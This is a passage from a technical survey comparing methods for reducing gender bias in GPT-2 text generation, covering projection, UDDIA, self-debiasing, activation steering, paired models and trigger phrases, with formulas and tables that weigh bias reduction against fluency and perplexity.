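Both calculations made "nurse" less likely, which is reasonable when the only evidence for the job is that the person is a woman. Other prompts give better evidence, such as "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", which is used in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021). GPT-2 may favour "doctor" here partly because the prompt mentions a man and partly because it mentions surgery. A good method would remove the influence of "man" and keep that of "surgery", whereas lowering the probability of "doctor" wherever it appears removes both.

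Suppose the prompt is "After nursing school, the woman worked as a", and GPT-2 gives "nurse" 90%, "doctor" 4% and "writer" 6%. The description of sexist text might raise "nurse" to 95%. With self-debiasing at $\lambda=60$, the factor for "nurse" would be $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, and its probability would drop to 31%. GPT-2 would then choose "doctor" or "writer" more than two-thirds of the time. The sentence would no longer follow naturally from its opening, but a fluency test would not detect this because the sentence would still be grammatical.

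Self-debiasing takes the prompt into account, since the predictions with and without the bias description both depend on it. But it doesn't distinguish between the reasons a token becomes more likely. The description might make "nurse" more likely because of a stereotype, or simply because it raises the probability of GPT-2's top prediction.

The program also has to evaluate each token before the rest of the sentence exists. The full sentence "The woman worked as a nurse before founding the hospital" isn't stereotyped, but the program may steer away from "nurse" before the later words are generated. Schick and colleagues suggest beam search as a partial remedy, because it can compare longer continuations.

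Tong and colleagues found a related problem with paired small models when they examined GPT-2 small's predictions after "The woman works in the hospital, she is a" and the same sentence about a man. Before debiasing, "nurse" was about ten times as likely for the woman as for the man. The correction moved "nurse" and "doctor" in the right directions, but the changes were not balanced. Ideally, "nurse" would become less likely for women and more likely for men, while its overall likelihood in a hospital prompt stayed the same.

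They suspect that the training sentences teach the pair of models to avoid the word "nurse" itself. The stereotype model learns from sentences such as "The woman works as a nurse", and the anti-stereotype model from sentences such as "The woman works as a doctor", so "nurse" appears only in the examples to avoid. Adding "The man works as a nurse" to the anti-stereotype examples might correct this, because the word would then appear in both sets and the models would have to rely on the gender of the person holding the job.

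The correction also made stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words less likely by nearly the same amount in StereoSet's gender sentences. On average, it lowered their combined probability by 0.0036 but narrowed the difference between them by only 0.0003.

Banning words is even worse. Schick and colleagues point out that a list of banned words can't stop biased sentences made of harmless words, and that it keeps the model from writing about whole subjects. The bias is in how the text connects a woman with a job, which a list of words can't represent.

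### Projecting gender out of the context

A more targeted approach removes the information that the prompt is about a woman and leaves the word "nurse" alone. Liang and colleagues do this with autoregressive iterative nullspace projection (A-INLP). *Autoregressive* means that the method acts at every step of generation.

GPT-2 computes the logit of a token $w$ as the dot product of the token's vector $e(w)$ and a vector $f(c)$ that represents the preceding text $c$. Both vectors have 768 entries in GPT-2 small. If a direction in this space distinguishes texts about women from texts about men, removing the component of $f(c)$ along that direction should make the prediction independent of gender.

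For example, suppose $f(c)$ has two entries and the first represents gender. The vector is (1, 2) after "The woman worked as a" and (−1, 2) after "The man worked as a". If the vector for "nurse" is (0.8, 1), its logit is 2.8 after the first prompt and 1.2 after the second. Setting the gender entry of $f(c)$ to zero makes the logit 2 after both prompts.

In GPT-2, gender doesn't occupy a single entry, so the method has to find the relevant directions first:

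1. The researchers collect texts and train a linear classifier to recognise gender from $f(c)$.
2. They remove the directions that the classifier used. With a single direction $u$ of length 1, the matrix that does this is $P=I-uu^{\top}$.
3. They train a new classifier on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat.

Liang and colleagues did this 80 times for gender. By the end, the classifier's accuracy was about 33%, no better than guessing among its three categories.

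During generation, the program multiplies $f(c)$ by the combined matrix $P$ and computes a debiased distribution:

$$\hat p(w\mid c)=\frac{\exp\left(e(w)^{\top}P f(c)\right)}{\sum_{v}\exp\left(e(v)^{\top}P f(c)\right)}$$

It then mixes this with the original distribution $p^{*}$:

$$p(w\mid c)=\alpha\,\hat p(w\mid c)+(1-\alpha)\,p^{*}(w\mid c)$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model is the original GPT-2, and at $\alpha=1$ it uses only the projected version. If the projection changed the probability of "nurse" from 50% to 30%, $\alpha=0.5$ would make it 40%. The same formulas appear in *FairPy* (2023), a toolkit for measuring and reducing bias that includes A-INLP.

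#### Choosing the mixture at each step

A researcher can fix $\alpha$ or let the program choose it for each token. For the second option, Liang and colleagues draw up a list of 500 "bias-sensitive" tokens, those whose GloVe vectors lie furthest along a gender direction. The direction comes from ten word pairs such as "he" and "she". At each step, the program takes the likely next tokens that are also on the list, a set $V'$, and calculates

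$$\alpha_t=\frac{\sum_{w\in V'}p^{*}(w\mid c)\,q(w)}{\sum_{w\in V'}p^{*}(w\mid c)}$$

where $q(w)$ is how strongly gendered the token is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The aim is to intervene more when the next token is more likely to be a sensitive one, but the formula doesn't quite do this because the division cancels out the total probability of the sensitive tokens. If the only candidate on the list has a probability of 1% and a $q$ of 0.8, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8, the same as if its probability were 90%. The program can therefore apply a strong correction even when a sensitive token is unlikely.

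The list also includes words that can legitimately appear in texts about women, such as "pregnant" and "midwife", along with "sassy" and "seductress". The most male words include "captain", "president" and "king". A-INLP uses the list only to set the strength of the debiasing, so it doesn't suppress these words directly.

#### Why projection can damage the text

The projection was meant to preserve the link between surgery and doctors, but it does so only if gender and topic occupy separate directions. Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the texts in their training set differed only in gender. If the texts about women mention hospitals more often, the classifier can use "hospital" as a clue to gender, and the projection will remove some of the information about hospitals. In their tests, more rounds of projection removed more bias but worsened the language modelling.

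They also found that at $\alpha=1$, rare and irrelevant tokens could suddenly become probable. The products of $f(c)$ with different token vectors are close together in GPT-2, so a small change in $f(c)$ can change how the tokens rank. Mixing in the original distribution makes this less damaging but doesn't prevent it. If the projected distribution gives 20% probability to tokens that don't fit, the program will still pick one of them at least 10% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$.

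The method also depends on detecting gender in ordinary prose. A classifier trained only on short templates was right 91.4% of the time on other templates but only 53.6% on varied texts from Wikipedia, Reddit, reviews and television dialogue. Adding varied texts and sentence fragments to the training data raised accuracy on the varied texts to 63.7%. A projection can remove only what the classifiers detect, so it may work less well on natural prompts than on templates such as "The woman worked as a".

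#### Results on GPT-2

Liang and colleagues measured the gender gap in regard using the two kinds of openings from Sheng and colleagues' 2019 study. The figures are differences, in percentage points, between texts about women and texts about men.

| Openings | Regard | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with A-INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Positive | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Respect | Neutral | 13.4 | 0.0 |
| Respect | Negative | 16.0 | 0.3 |
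| Occupation | Positive | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Occupation | Neutral | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Occupation | Negative | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The method substantially reduced negative regard, especially for the openings about respect. The gaps of 0.0 and 0.3 points are probably partly due to luck, because even an unbiased model would usually show a larger gap in a sample of a few hundred texts. For the occupation openings, the method removed a little over half of the gap in negative regard.

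On StereoSet's gender items, the stereotype score fell from 62.67 to 60.56, and the language-modelling score fell from 93.28 to 91.68. By this measure, the method made GPT-2 only slightly less stereotyped.

People also rated the text for clarity and content, and the averages barely changed. Clarity went from 4.97 to 4.93 out of 5, and content from 4.99 to 4.93. But these texts were about religious groups, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about sentences describing women and men. One sample about a man reads "The man started working as an actor and learned the ropes of news", which is grammatical but changes topic halfway through.

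Liang and colleagues spent 740 seconds preparing the projection. Generating a sentence of about 25 words then took 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.12 for GPT-2 alone. Yang and colleagues measured a larger slowdown, to 1.78 seconds per 100 tokens, and memory use of 2.09 gigabytes.

Liang and colleagues also noticed that correcting the first sensitive token often left the rest of the sentence less biased without further intervention. Their examples are about Muslims, but the same should hold for gender, because once GPT-2 has written that a woman worked as a doctor, the following words have to fit a doctor. A program could therefore intervene only at a few decisive tokens, which would also limit the damage to the text.

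### Adjusting GPT-2 only when a threshold is passed

UDDIA, the method of Yang and colleagues, checks at each step how gendered the next-token prediction is and changes the model only if the result exceeds a threshold. It adjusts GPT-2's *bias terms*, which are numbers that each layer adds to its results and have nothing to do with social bias.

The program first needs an estimate of how strongly each token is associated with women and with men. Yang and colleagues take lists of female and male words, find the main direction of each list in the space of word vectors, and compare every token with the two directions. This gives $p_\omega(a\mid w)$, the estimated probability that token $w$ belongs with gender $a$. They then combine these estimates with general word frequencies to get two distributions of tokens, one typical of texts about women and one typical of texts about men.

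Generation then proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-2 predicts the next token as usual.
2. The program measures the Hellinger distance from this prediction to the female distribution and to the male distribution.
3. If the two distances differ by no more than a threshold $\tau$, the program draws a token and moves on.
4. If they differ by more, the program computes a loss, adjusts the bias terms to reduce it, and predicts the token again.

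For gender, Yang and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.12. Distances of 0.45 and 0.30 would trigger an adjustment, while 0.45 and 0.40 would not. A lower threshold triggers adjustments more often, and a higher learning rate makes each adjustment larger. One adjustment per step was enough in their experiments.

The loss has two parts. The first measures how much the next token reveals about gender:

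$$\mathcal L_t=\sum_w p(w)\sum_a p_\omega(a\mid w)\log\frac{p_\omega(a\mid w)}{p(a)}$$

For debiasing, $p(a)$ is one half for each gender. A token adds more to the loss the more strongly gendered it is, and nothing if it is equally associated with both genders. Suppose the three jobs are scored by how female they are, with 0.9 for "nurse", 0.3 for "doctor" and 0.5 for "writer". With the original probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, the loss is 0.20. Moving 20 percentage points from "nurse" to "writer" would lower it to 0.13.

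On its own, this part would also discourage harmless gendered words such as "herself". Yang and colleagues therefore add a second part that takes the preceding text $c$ into account:

$$\mathcal L_c=\sum_w p(w\mid c)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\omega(a\mid w,c)\,\|\,p_\omega(a\mid w)\right)$$

UDDIA compares the gender association of a token combined with the preceding text to that of the token alone. This is meant to keep the continuation consistent with what came before. But the program represents the whole text as the average of its word vectors and measures only how female or male that average is. It doesn't separately measure whether "doctor" suits a sentence about surgery. UDDIA protects such links mainly by leaving most of GPT-2's weights unchanged and not intervening at every step.

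The bias terms return to their original values only before each new prompt, so a correction made for a job title still affects the words that follow. The threshold can also miss bias that builds up over a sentence, since a text could present a woman as slow and unreliable without any single prediction being strongly gendered.

Computing the adjustments takes extra memory because the program has to trace how each bias term affects the loss. Yang and colleagues measured 2.45 gigabytes of memory and 1.56 seconds per 100 tokens. The method needs no training texts.

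### Activation steering

Another way to change the model's internal state is to add a fixed vector to it. Dubey (2025), in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, wrote 70 neutral statements and 70 biased ones, ran them through GPT-2, and recorded the activity at each layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$\vec v=\bar a_{\text{neutral}}-\bar a_{\text{biased}}$$

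During generation, the program adds $\alpha\vec v$ to the activations at one layer, where $\alpha$ controls the strength of the steering. This is one addition per token, so it takes almost no extra computation.

The paper calls the model "gpt2-large" but gives its size as 1.5 billion parameters, which is the size of GPT-2 XL. The paper's results cover layers 0 to 35, which matches GPT-2 large but not XL.

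Dubey chose layer 16 because a simple classifier could separate biased from neutral statements there without an error. But the reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 42 statements, and the biased and neutral statements differ in more than bias. "Women are too emotional to be CEOs" is a generalisation about a group, while "The engineer solved the problem efficiently" describes one event. The classifier could have learned that difference, in which case the steering vector would push GPT-2 away from general statements about people. The statements also covered race, age, religion and other categories, so the vector isn't specific to gender.

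The paper contains three steered samples and no scores for bias or fluency. For the prompt "Women are not suitable for", steered GPT-2 continued "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". The continuation stops following from the prompt after two words and still presents men as more suitable. In another sample, women "should always allow the men to start". Three samples can't show how often steering produces such text, but they give no reason to prefer activation steering for GPT-2 until someone measures its effect on both bias and relevance.

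## Choosing how strongly to debias, and comparing methods

Most steering methods have a strength setting, such as $\lambda$ in self-debiasing or the threshold in UDDIA. In retraining, the number of training steps plays the same role. Stronger debiasing usually narrows the gender gap further but damages the text more. If one method narrows the gap by 40% and another by 20%, the first may be better, or it may have been run at a higher strength. To find out which, a researcher has to measure bias and quality at several strengths of each method.

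### Plotting bias against quality

A sound comparison follows these steps:

1. Choose a main measure of bias and a measure of quality, and decide how much quality the debiased model may lose.
2. Test the original model and several strengths of each method on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings and several random seeds.
3. Plot each setting as a point, with bias on one axis and quality on the other.
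4. Discard any setting that another setting beats on both.
5. Of the settings within the quality limit, take the one with the least bias.
6. Test that setting on prompts that played no part in choosing it.

If $B(s)$ is the bias at strength $s$, and the limit is a rise in perplexity of a fraction $r$, step 5 chooses

$$s^*=\arg\min_s B(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{PPL}(s)\le(1+r)\,\mathrm{PPL}(0)$$

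where $s=0$ is the original model.

Yang and colleagues, for example, let UDDIA adjust different amounts of GPT-2 small and measured the results with simple templates such as "The woman had a job as". Perplexity here is measured on the generated text.

| Adjusted part of GPT-2 | Regard gap | Sentiment gap | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 5.57 | 2.89 | 10.77 | – |
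| Top 3 layers | 5.24 | 2.05 | 11.49 | 7% |
| Top 6 layers | 4.09 | 0.04 | 13.71 | 27% |
| All 12 layers | 3.54 | 0.79 | 12.27 | 14% |
| All 12 layers, only some bias terms | 2.50 | 4.37 | 13.04 | 21% |

If regard is the main measure, the version with six layers can be ruled out, because adjusting all 12 gives a smaller gap and a lower perplexity. The choice between the others then depends on the quality limit. With a limit of 10%, the choice is the version that adjusts the top three layers. At 15% it is the version that adjusts all 12, and at 25% it is the version in the last row. Someone who set the limit after seeing the results could justify any of the three.

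The last row also shows the risk of relying on one measure of bias. The version in that row has the smallest regard gap, but its sentiment gap is wider than the original model's. A researcher could exclude it by adding a rule that no other gap may grow.

Step 6 matters because the best of many noisy measurements is usually the best partly by chance. Suppose ten settings all have the same true gap, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest of the ten measured gaps will be about 1.5 points too low on average. In the table above, the original model's regard gap had a standard deviation of 1.18 over five runs, so the difference between 5.57 and 5.24 could easily be noise.

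### What happens as the strength increases

An early strength sweep came from Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*. They trained recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model than GPT-2, and added a penalty for word vectors that lie along a gender direction. The weight $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalty. They then generated text and gave each word $w$ the bias score

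$$\log\frac{P(w\mid f)}{P(w\mid m)}$$

where $P(w\mid f)$ and $P(w\mid m)$ measure how often the word occurs near female and male words. The table gives the average size of this score, ignoring its sign, for models trained on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The first bias column counts gendered words up to ten words away. The second counts them at any distance but gives nearby ones more weight.

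| Weight $\lambda$ | Bias within ten words | Bias at any distance | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 118.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 116.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 116.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 121.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 120.6 |

Bordia and Bowman concluded that the penalty works up to an optimal weight, beyond which perplexity rises and the model becomes unstable. Perplexity rose by at most about 3% on any of their three collections of text. But at a weight of 1.0, bias within ten words was higher than with no penalty, so stronger debiasing would have been worse even if fluency did not matter.

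However, every weight made the model more biased according to the second measure. The best weight by the first measure also varied, from 0.01 on Wikipedia articles to 0.5 on the news articles, so a weight that suits one model and set of texts may be wrong for another.

Tong and colleagues found a similar disagreement between bias measures when they used their paired small models. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 5, and language modelling got worse as $\alpha$ rose. The Hellinger distance between predictions for women and men was lowest at $\alpha=3$, but the stereotype score was closest to 50 at $\alpha=1$. They used $\alpha=1$ in all their other experiments.

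The two measures have different targets, which may explain the disagreement. Suppose GPT-2 gives "nurse" a probability of 0.50 and "doctor" 0.20 after "The woman worked as a", a ratio of 2.5. After the same prompt about a man, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60, a ratio of 1/6. Let the correction divide the woman's ratio by $3^{\alpha}$ and leave the man's unchanged. The two words become equally likely for the woman when

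$$\frac{2.5}{3^{\alpha}}=1,\qquad \alpha=0.83$$

which is the ideal for a test like StereoSet, where the model should have no preference between the options. But the woman's ratio matches the man's only when

$$\frac{2.5}{3^{\alpha}}=\frac16,\qquad \alpha=2.46$$

At that strength, GPT-2 is six times as likely to call the woman a doctor as a nurse, the same ratio as for the man. A researcher has to decide which of these outcomes counts as fair before looking for the best strength.

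Yang and colleagues drew trade-off curves for three steering methods, again using simple templates. Changing UDDIA's threshold produced a range of compromises between bias and perplexity, and UDDIA had the best curve of the three. Changing $\lambda$ in self-debiasing made little difference to the results. A-INLP was sensitive to its setting, and fixed values gave unstable perplexity, so the researchers let the program choose the mixture at each step. UDDIA reduced bias less in larger versions of GPT-2, which is another reason to repeat the sweep for each model.

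A program can also enforce a perplexity limit on each text, as Yang and colleagues did with a version of UDDIA that reduces toxicity in GPT-2 large. The program first adjusts the top 18 layers and generates a continuation. If the continuation's perplexity under the original model is above the limit, the program starts again with three fewer layers adjusted. If no attempt passes, it keeps the continuation with the lowest perplexity.

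On 1,000 prompts, adding a perplexity limit of 30 reduced average perplexity from 47.1 to 22.4, while the toxicity rate rose only from 4.0% to 4.3%. The limit prevented most of the damage to fluency. In a larger test, perplexity was 22.6, below the original model's 25.5. Low perplexity can be a sign of bland text, but people rated fluency at 3.77 out of 5, close to the original's 3.86. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a limit near the original model's perplexity. The main drawback is speed, since each token took 0.70 seconds instead of 0.03.

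### Four steering methods on GPT-2 small

Yang and colleagues also compared UDDIA with trigger phrases, self-debiasing and A-INLP under the same sampling settings. They used 20 simple templates and a more varied set of 1,000 prompts adapted from BOLD, and averaged the results from the two sets. The regard gap is the average difference between women and men in the shares of texts about them that are positive, neutral and negative.

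| Method | Regard gap | Generated-text perplexity | Language-modelling score | Combined quality (lower is better) | Human fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 3.74 | 11.35 | 68.85 | 33.15 | 4.03 |
| A-INLP | 3.61 | 18.40 | 68.74 | 36.27 | 2.03 |
| Self-debiasing | 2.86 | 18.60 | 49.15 | 54.15 | – |
| Trigger phrase | 3.01 | 10.63 | 64.81 | 36.76 | – |
| UDDIA | 2.28 | 12.66 | 71.75 | 30.96 | 3.82 |

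UDDIA beat A-INLP and self-debiasing on both regard and perplexity. It narrowed the regard gap by 39% and raised perplexity by 12%. The trigger phrase narrowed the gap by only 20% but lowered perplexity below the original model's, so neither it nor UDDIA is better on both measures.

A-INLP barely changed the regard gap, and people gave its text half the original's fluency rating. One of its continuations describes a woman as "highly experienced highly skilled experienced highly experienced highly skilled". But the combined quality score worsened only from 33.15 to 36.27, or 9%. The published values match the formula

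$$Q=\sqrt{\mathrm{PPL}^2+(100-LMS)^2}$$

where $LMS$ is the language-modelling score. For A-INLP this is $\sqrt{18.40^2+31.26^2}$, and the second term makes up about three quarters of the sum. That term hardly changed, so it concealed most of the 62% rise in perplexity. The balance between the two terms is also arbitrary. If the scorer had given perplexities around 50, as in Gupta and colleagues' study, perplexity would have dominated instead.

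The formula also gives UDDIA a better score than the original GPT-2, although people rated UDDIA's text slightly less fluent. Some of that text contradicts the prompt. One continuation of "The man worked as" reads "a waitress at a bar and was a regular at the bar, she said". The sentence is grammatical and the job is not stereotypically male, but the text calls the man "a waitress" and "she".

MAUVE scores, which compare generated text with human text, support the human ratings. The original model scored 0.416, UDDIA 0.438 and A-INLP 0.334. For individual sentences, the correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was only 0.41 in absolute value, so perplexity can't replace the ratings. Nobody rated the text from the trigger phrase or self-debiasing.

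#### How the prompts affect the comparison

Averaging the results from the two sets of prompts hides some large differences. A-INLP reduced the Hellinger distance from 16.14 to 9.14 with the templates but increased it from 14.34 to 23.19 with the varied prompts, so the average rose only slightly, from 15.24 to 16.16. The trigger phrase narrowed the regard gap from 5.57 to 4.12 with the templates but barely changed it with the varied prompts, from 1.91 to 1.88.

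UDDIA narrowed the regard gap with both sets of prompts, from 5.57 to 3.54 and from 1.91 to 1.01. Both drops are large compared with the variation between runs. But with the varied prompts, its toxicity gap grew from 0.42 to 1.16.

How much UDDIA reduced bias also depended on the length of the text. Yang and colleagues combined the regard, sentiment and toxicity gaps into one figure and measured it with templates at four lengths. UDDIA reduced this figure by 8% at 20 tokens, 43% at 30, 11% at 40 and 38% at 50. The main comparison used 30 tokens, where the benefit was largest, so a typical user may see less improvement than the main table suggests.

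#### Why held-out perplexity ranks the methods differently

Yang and colleagues also measured held-out perplexity on WikiText-2, which was 39.8 for the original GPT-2, 40.5 with the trigger phrase and 1,963 with UDDIA. During generation, UDDIA can avoid words that it has made improbable, but this test scores it on every word in the article, including those. Its adjustments may also build up more over a 200-token passage than over a 30-token continuation. UDDIA would meet a 15% limit on generated-text perplexity but far exceed the same limit on held-out perplexity, so whoever sets the limit has to specify which measure it applies to. Generated-text perplexity is more relevant for a method that only steers generation.

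The figures for A-INLP are harder to believe. They were 3,622 with a fixed mixture of $\alpha=0.6$ and 39,656 with $\alpha=0.7$. In the published formula, the mixture always retains a share $1-\alpha$ of each token's original probability. Perplexity therefore can't exceed the original value divided by $1-\alpha$:

$$\frac{39.8}{1-0.6}=99.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{39.8}{1-0.7}=132.7$$

Either the code mixes the predictions differently or the test went wrong. If the same code produced the text that people rated, the fluency rating of 2.03 may not reflect A-INLP as Liang and colleagues described it. In their own test, A-INLP hardly reduced clarity.

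### Paired small models on GPT-2 small and medium

Tong and colleagues tested their method on two sizes of GPT-2. The "stereotype model only" version replaces the anti-stereotype model with an untuned copy. Regard gaps come from BOLD's gender prompts, and perplexity is measured on held-out text from WikiText-2.

| Model and method | Regard gap | Hellinger distance | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score | Perplexity |
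|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 small** | 0.56 | 15.88 | 62.67 | 93.28 | 24.77 |
| Paired models | 1.20 | 14.41 | 58.07 | 92.53 | 25.85 |
| Stereotype model only | 0.73 | 17.44 | 63.57 | 89.34 | 35.94 |
| Paired models trained on StereoSet | 0.58 | 13.44 | 46.64 | 92.82 | 25.68 |
| **GPT-2 medium** | 1.97 | 13.53 | 65.58 | 93.58 | 19.10 |
| Paired models | 1.47 | 12.98 | 63.12 | 92.40 | 20.12 |
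| Stereotype model only | 0.85 | 15.48 | 65.44 | 90.60 | 27.06 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 3.06 | 13.44 | 62.45 | 93.05 | 27.12 |
| Trigger phrase | 0.49 | 23.01 | 59.32 | 87.01 | 19.38 |

The paired models raised perplexity by only 4% to 5% and reduced both the Hellinger distance and the stereotype score at each model size. The results for regard were less consistent. On GPT-2 small, the stereotype score improved from 62.67 to 58.07, but the regard gap widened from 0.56 to 1.20.

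Tong and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the wider regard gap may be due to chance. With about 16,000 texts, half about each gender and 30% negative, each measured gap would have a standard error of at least 0.7 percentage points. The widening on GPT-2 small and the narrowing from 1.97 to 1.47 on GPT-2 medium are both smaller than that, so these regard results do not show whether the paired models help or harm.

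Training the small models on StereoSet changed the stereotype score the most, lowering it to 46.64, past the supposed ideal of 50. The regard gap barely changed. The stereotype score also comes from StereoSet, so the models were trained on the test material, and Tong and colleagues warn about overfitting to a particular dataset.

Direct fine-tuning also lowered the stereotype score, but the toxicity gap rose from 0.23 to 2.66 on GPT-2 medium. Tong and colleagues suspect that toxic language in their Reddit training sentences and some poorly designed examples caused the increase. The paired models had a toxicity gap of 0.18, possibly because subtracting one fine-tuned copy from another cancels much of the toxic language.

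Tong and colleagues tested perplexity once for all kinds of bias, and they report the same figures for GPT-2 medium under gender, race and religion. They used different training sentences for each kind, so the 5% rise in perplexity may not be exact for the gender version.

They also ran the version with only the stereotype model at $\alpha=1$, like the paired models, although the same $\alpha$ clearly raises its perplexity much more. A lower $\alpha$ might have made that version competitive. It would be fairer to choose $\alpha$ separately for each version so that both had the same perplexity, and then compare their bias.

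Results were similarly mixed for the newer Llama 3.2 3B. The paired models lowered its stereotype score from 67.30 to 62.39, but raised its perplexity from 10.36 to 11.03 and the Hellinger distance from 19.41 to 25.82.

### Why studies disagree about trigger phrases

Trigger phrases seem to barely affect text quality in some tests but severely reduce it in others. The table shows the quality results from three studies. The study by Tong and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, and the other two used GPT-2 small.

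| Study | Measure of quality | Original | With trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Held-out perplexity | 39.80 | 40.52 |
| Tong and colleagues | Held-out perplexity | 19.10 | 19.38 |
| Yang and colleagues | Language-modelling score | 68.85 | 64.81 |
| Tong and colleagues | Language-modelling score | 93.58 | 87.01 |
| Yang and colleagues | Generated-text perplexity | 11.35 | 10.63 |
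| Gupta and colleagues | Generated-text perplexity | 54.04 | 71.44 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Human rank, from 1 (worst) to 3 | 2.55 | 1.12 |

Where two studies used held-out perplexity or the language-modelling score, they agree. The phrase raised held-out perplexity by less than 2% but clearly lowered the language-modelling score. The length of the test texts probably explains the difference. In a long Wikipedia passage, the model soon has plenty of ordinary text to predict from, so the phrase matters less. StereoSet's sentences average only about eight words, so the odd tokens in front of them have much more influence.

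Tong and colleagues' probability measurements support this explanation. On StereoSet's gender sentences, the phrase mostly made both the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options less likely. It lowered their combined probability by 0.0182, five times as much as the paired models did, but narrowed the difference between them by only 0.0013.

The results for generated text differ partly because the studies used different phrases and prompts. In Yang and colleagues' samples, the phrase led GPT-2 to write about medical research. It began its continuation of "The woman was regarded as" with "having no abnormal activity in blood flow", and described a man as "having a mean plasma level of 0.5%". Such formulaic writing is easy to predict, and the phrase lowered perplexity on the simple templates from 10.77 to 9.09, even though the text no longer fitted the prompts. When Yang and colleagues tested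 GPT-2 large on separate prompts chosen to bring out toxic text, a trigger phrase instead raised perplexity from 24.6 to 33.1.

Gupta and colleagues used prompts about professions from BOLD and noticed that the model sometimes continued the trigger phrase instead of the prompt. Their annotators judged whether each text fitted its prompt, so they marked down this fault, which perplexity can miss. Sheng and colleagues, who introduced the method, had asked only about grammar and found no loss in grammatical quality.

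Gupta and colleagues report 1.12 ± 0.41 both for the average rank out of 3 and for the average quality rating out of 6. One of these figures may be a mistake, because the mean and standard deviation are very unlikely to both match on two different scales. The rank is probably correct, since the three ranks for each prompt should add up to 6 and the published averages add up to 6.01. The rating can't be checked this way, but even without the rating, the ranks show that annotators nearly always put the trigger-phrase text last.

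The drift in subject may also account for some of the reduction in bias. A sentence about blood plasma is neutral towards both women and men, so the regard gap can shrink because the text no longer describes people. Next-token predictions became less similar with the trigger phrase. The Hellinger distance rose from 15.24 to 20.99 in Yang and colleagues' study and from 13.53 to 23.01 in Tong and colleagues'. The phrase did raise Gupta and colleagues' equitability ratio from 0.561 to 0.839 on GPT-2 small, but only from about 0.5 to 0.59 on DistilGPT-2. Anyone considering a trigger phrase should first have people check whether the text still follows from the prompt.

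### A 2025 benchmark of debiasing costs

*Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested how several debiasing methods affect GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B on truthfulness, factual knowledge and the accuracy of summaries, which perplexity does not measure. Its measure of harm was average toxicity, not a gender gap, so the benchmark is more useful for judging the side effects of debiasing than for judging how well debiasing works.

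The table gives some of their results for GPT-2. INLP is the projection method that A-INLP builds on, and Sentence Debiasing removes a gender direction from the representation of a whole sentence. Overlap is measured by ROUGE, which compares an answer's words with those of human reference answers. A language model judged the truthfulness of the answers.

| Method | Repetitive texts | Toxicity | Overlap with reference answers | Judged truthfulness |
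|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 1.4% | 0.005 | 0.42 | 35.4 |
| Gender-swapped data | 1.1% | 0.007 | 0.40 | 50.0 |
| Self-debiasing | 1.5% | 0.001 | 0.42 | 35.4 |
| INLP | 19.8% | 0.020 | 0.35 | 43.0 |
| Sentence Debiasing | 94.9% | 0.029 | 0.04 | 56.8 |

Sentence Debiasing made nearly all of GPT-2's texts repetitive and also increased their toxicity. It still received the highest truthfulness score in the table, possibly because text that asserts almost nothing contains few falsehoods. Neither self-debiasing nor retraining on gender-swapped data noticeably increased repetition. However, self-debiasing's scores on all four truthfulness measures were identical to the original model's, so it may not have been active in that test.

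When Korkmaz and colleagues had the models summarise Reddit posts, gender-swapped data lowered the toxicity of GPT-2's summaries from 0.048 to 0.007 but roughly halved their faithfulness to the posts, from 0.118 to 0.061. Measuring only repetition would not have revealed this loss. Anyone who plans to summarise text with a debiased model should therefore limit the loss of faithfulness as well as fluency.

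Korkmaz and colleagues also propose a method of their own, contrastive learning. It trains the model to represent accurate paraphrases as similar, and toxic or factually altered versions as different. They varied the weight of this training goal for GPT-2:

| Weight | Faithfulness | Toxicity of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.118 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.106 | 0.043 |
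| 4 | 0.136 | 0.041 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.054 |
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.057 |

A weight of 4 beat every other setting, including the original model, on both measures. As in Bordia and Bowman's experiment, the best strength was in the middle. But Korkmaz and colleagues chose the weight using the same summarisation dataset on which they report the improvement, so the true gain is probably smaller. Self-debiasing had a higher faithfulness of 0.150, but its toxicity was the same as the original model's, so neither method beats the other on both measures.

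They conclude that larger models withstand debiasing better, but the evidence is weak because it comes from three models and the middle-sized one did worst. Performance declined in 55% of comparisons for GPT-2, 81% for Phi-2 and 44% for Llama 2.

Korkmaz and colleagues say the trade-off between debiasing and language modelling is consistent with the earlier survey by Meade and colleagues. In that survey, retraining GPT-2 on gender-swapped Wikipedia text worsened both the stereotype score and perplexity, so anyone plotting bias against quality would have rejected that setting immediately.

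### Which figures can be compared across papers

Results for the unmodified GPT-2 small show how much the measurements themselves differ:

| Measure | Yang and colleagues | Tong and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regard gap | 3.74 | 0.56 | – |
| Language-modelling score | 68.85 | 93.28 | – |
| Held-out perplexity | 39.80 | 24.77 | 25.17 |
| Generated-text perplexity | 11.35 | – | 54.04 |

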